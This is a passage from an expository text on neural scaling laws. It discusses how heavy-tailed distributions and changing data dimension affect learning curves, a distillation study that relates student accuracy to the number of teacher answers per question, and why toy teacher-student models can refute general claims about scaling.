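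**Heavy tails.** Two distributions can have the same covariance but differ in how often extreme values occur, and this difference affects a classification loss. Loureiro and colleagues generated artificial images with a network already trained on CIFAR-10. Their normal model accurately predicted the learning curve for logistic regression on these images, with labels from a trained teacher network, but not the curve for real images with real labels. For real images, the distribution of the student's outputs differed from the normal prediction mostly in its tails.

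**Changing dimension.** Inputs drawn uniformly from a cube have the same dimension at every scale, but the estimates for text are 7 within a passage and more than 90 between passages. The exponent could therefore change as a student learns finer differences, as with the pancake-shaped data that Sharma and Kaplan imagined. An experimenter could imitate this change in dimension by giving some input coordinates a much narrower range than others.

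In distillation, the student's progress on the real task depends on what the teacher knows. In *When Does Generating More Help?*, Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by keeping the teacher and the set of questions the same and generating more answers to those questions.

They used about 1,800 mathematics questions and 2,000 physics questions. For each question, they sampled answers from a large language model until they had 32 correct ones, and then trained smaller models on the first r of them, for r from 1 to 32. They describe the student's accuracy P as

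P(r) ≈ P∞ − A · r^(−α),

where P∞ is the best accuracy that this teacher and these questions can produce. The formula comes from a simple model of coverage. If a useful reasoning step appears in a share q of the teacher's answers, the chance that it is still missing after r answers is (1 − q)^r. For a step that appears in 20% of answers, this is less than 0.1% after 32 answers, but for one that appears in 1% of answers it is still 72%. Common steps soon stop contributing, and the rare ones determine how slowly the accuracy approaches its limit.

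Accuracy rose with r at a diminishing rate. On mathematics, students of DeepSeek-V3.1 reached 39% or 42% at 32 answers per question, depending on the student. Students of the weaker Qwen2.5-72B reached 34% and had nearly stopped improving. Guo and colleagues fitted the formula to r up to 16, and it predicted the accuracy at r = 32 well. That is only one doubling beyond the fitted range, so the limit P∞ is an extrapolation. They also did not observe the rare reasoning steps directly.

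The next experiments kept the number of training examples fixed but varied the mix of questions and answers. When that number was large, adding real questions worked better than generating more answers to fewer questions. Questions that the teacher model generated from the existing ones did no better than more answers to the originals.

Guo and colleagues measured accuracy on real test questions. An ordinary teacher-student experiment would not reveal the same limit, because its test labels also come from the teacher. The loss could fall to zero along a perfect power law while the student's performance on the real task stopped improving. This applies to the students that Barkeshli and colleagues trained with language-model teachers, because the students' loss measures distance from a small transformer's predictions rather than from real text.

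### The case for toy models

Artificial tasks are still useful despite these gaps, because a teacher-student experiment can refute a general claim even if its task doesn't resemble real data. Any claim about all tasks must also hold for a network learning from a random teacher. Experiments with random walks on graphs disproved the claim that a loss follows a power law only if the data do. Rosenfeld's results with noiseless labels disproved the claim that a plateau must come from noise.

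Toy models can also isolate the cause of a change in the exponent, which collections of photographs don't allow. Replacing MNIST with CIFAR-10 changes the dimension, the smoothness, the number of colours and the difficulty of the classes all at once, so we can't tell from the two exponents which change mattered. In a toy model, Sharma and Kaplan kept nine inputs and changed only how they interact, which doubled the exponent.

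A positive result is weaker evidence. If a random teacher produces an exponent close to that of real data, the mechanism could be responsible for the real exponent, but several mechanisms can produce the same one. Evidence that the mechanism operates in real data has to come from a more specific prediction, such as the matching curves for different context lengths in Cagnetta and colleagues' work.

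Mixed experiments can help locate where a theory stops working. Loureiro and colleagues' comparison changed both the images and the labels, so it can't show which of them caused the failure on real CIFAR-10. Rosenfeld's method can separate the two by labeling real images with a trained teacher. Logistic regression on this data would follow the normal model if the real labels caused the failure, and would depart from it if the images did.
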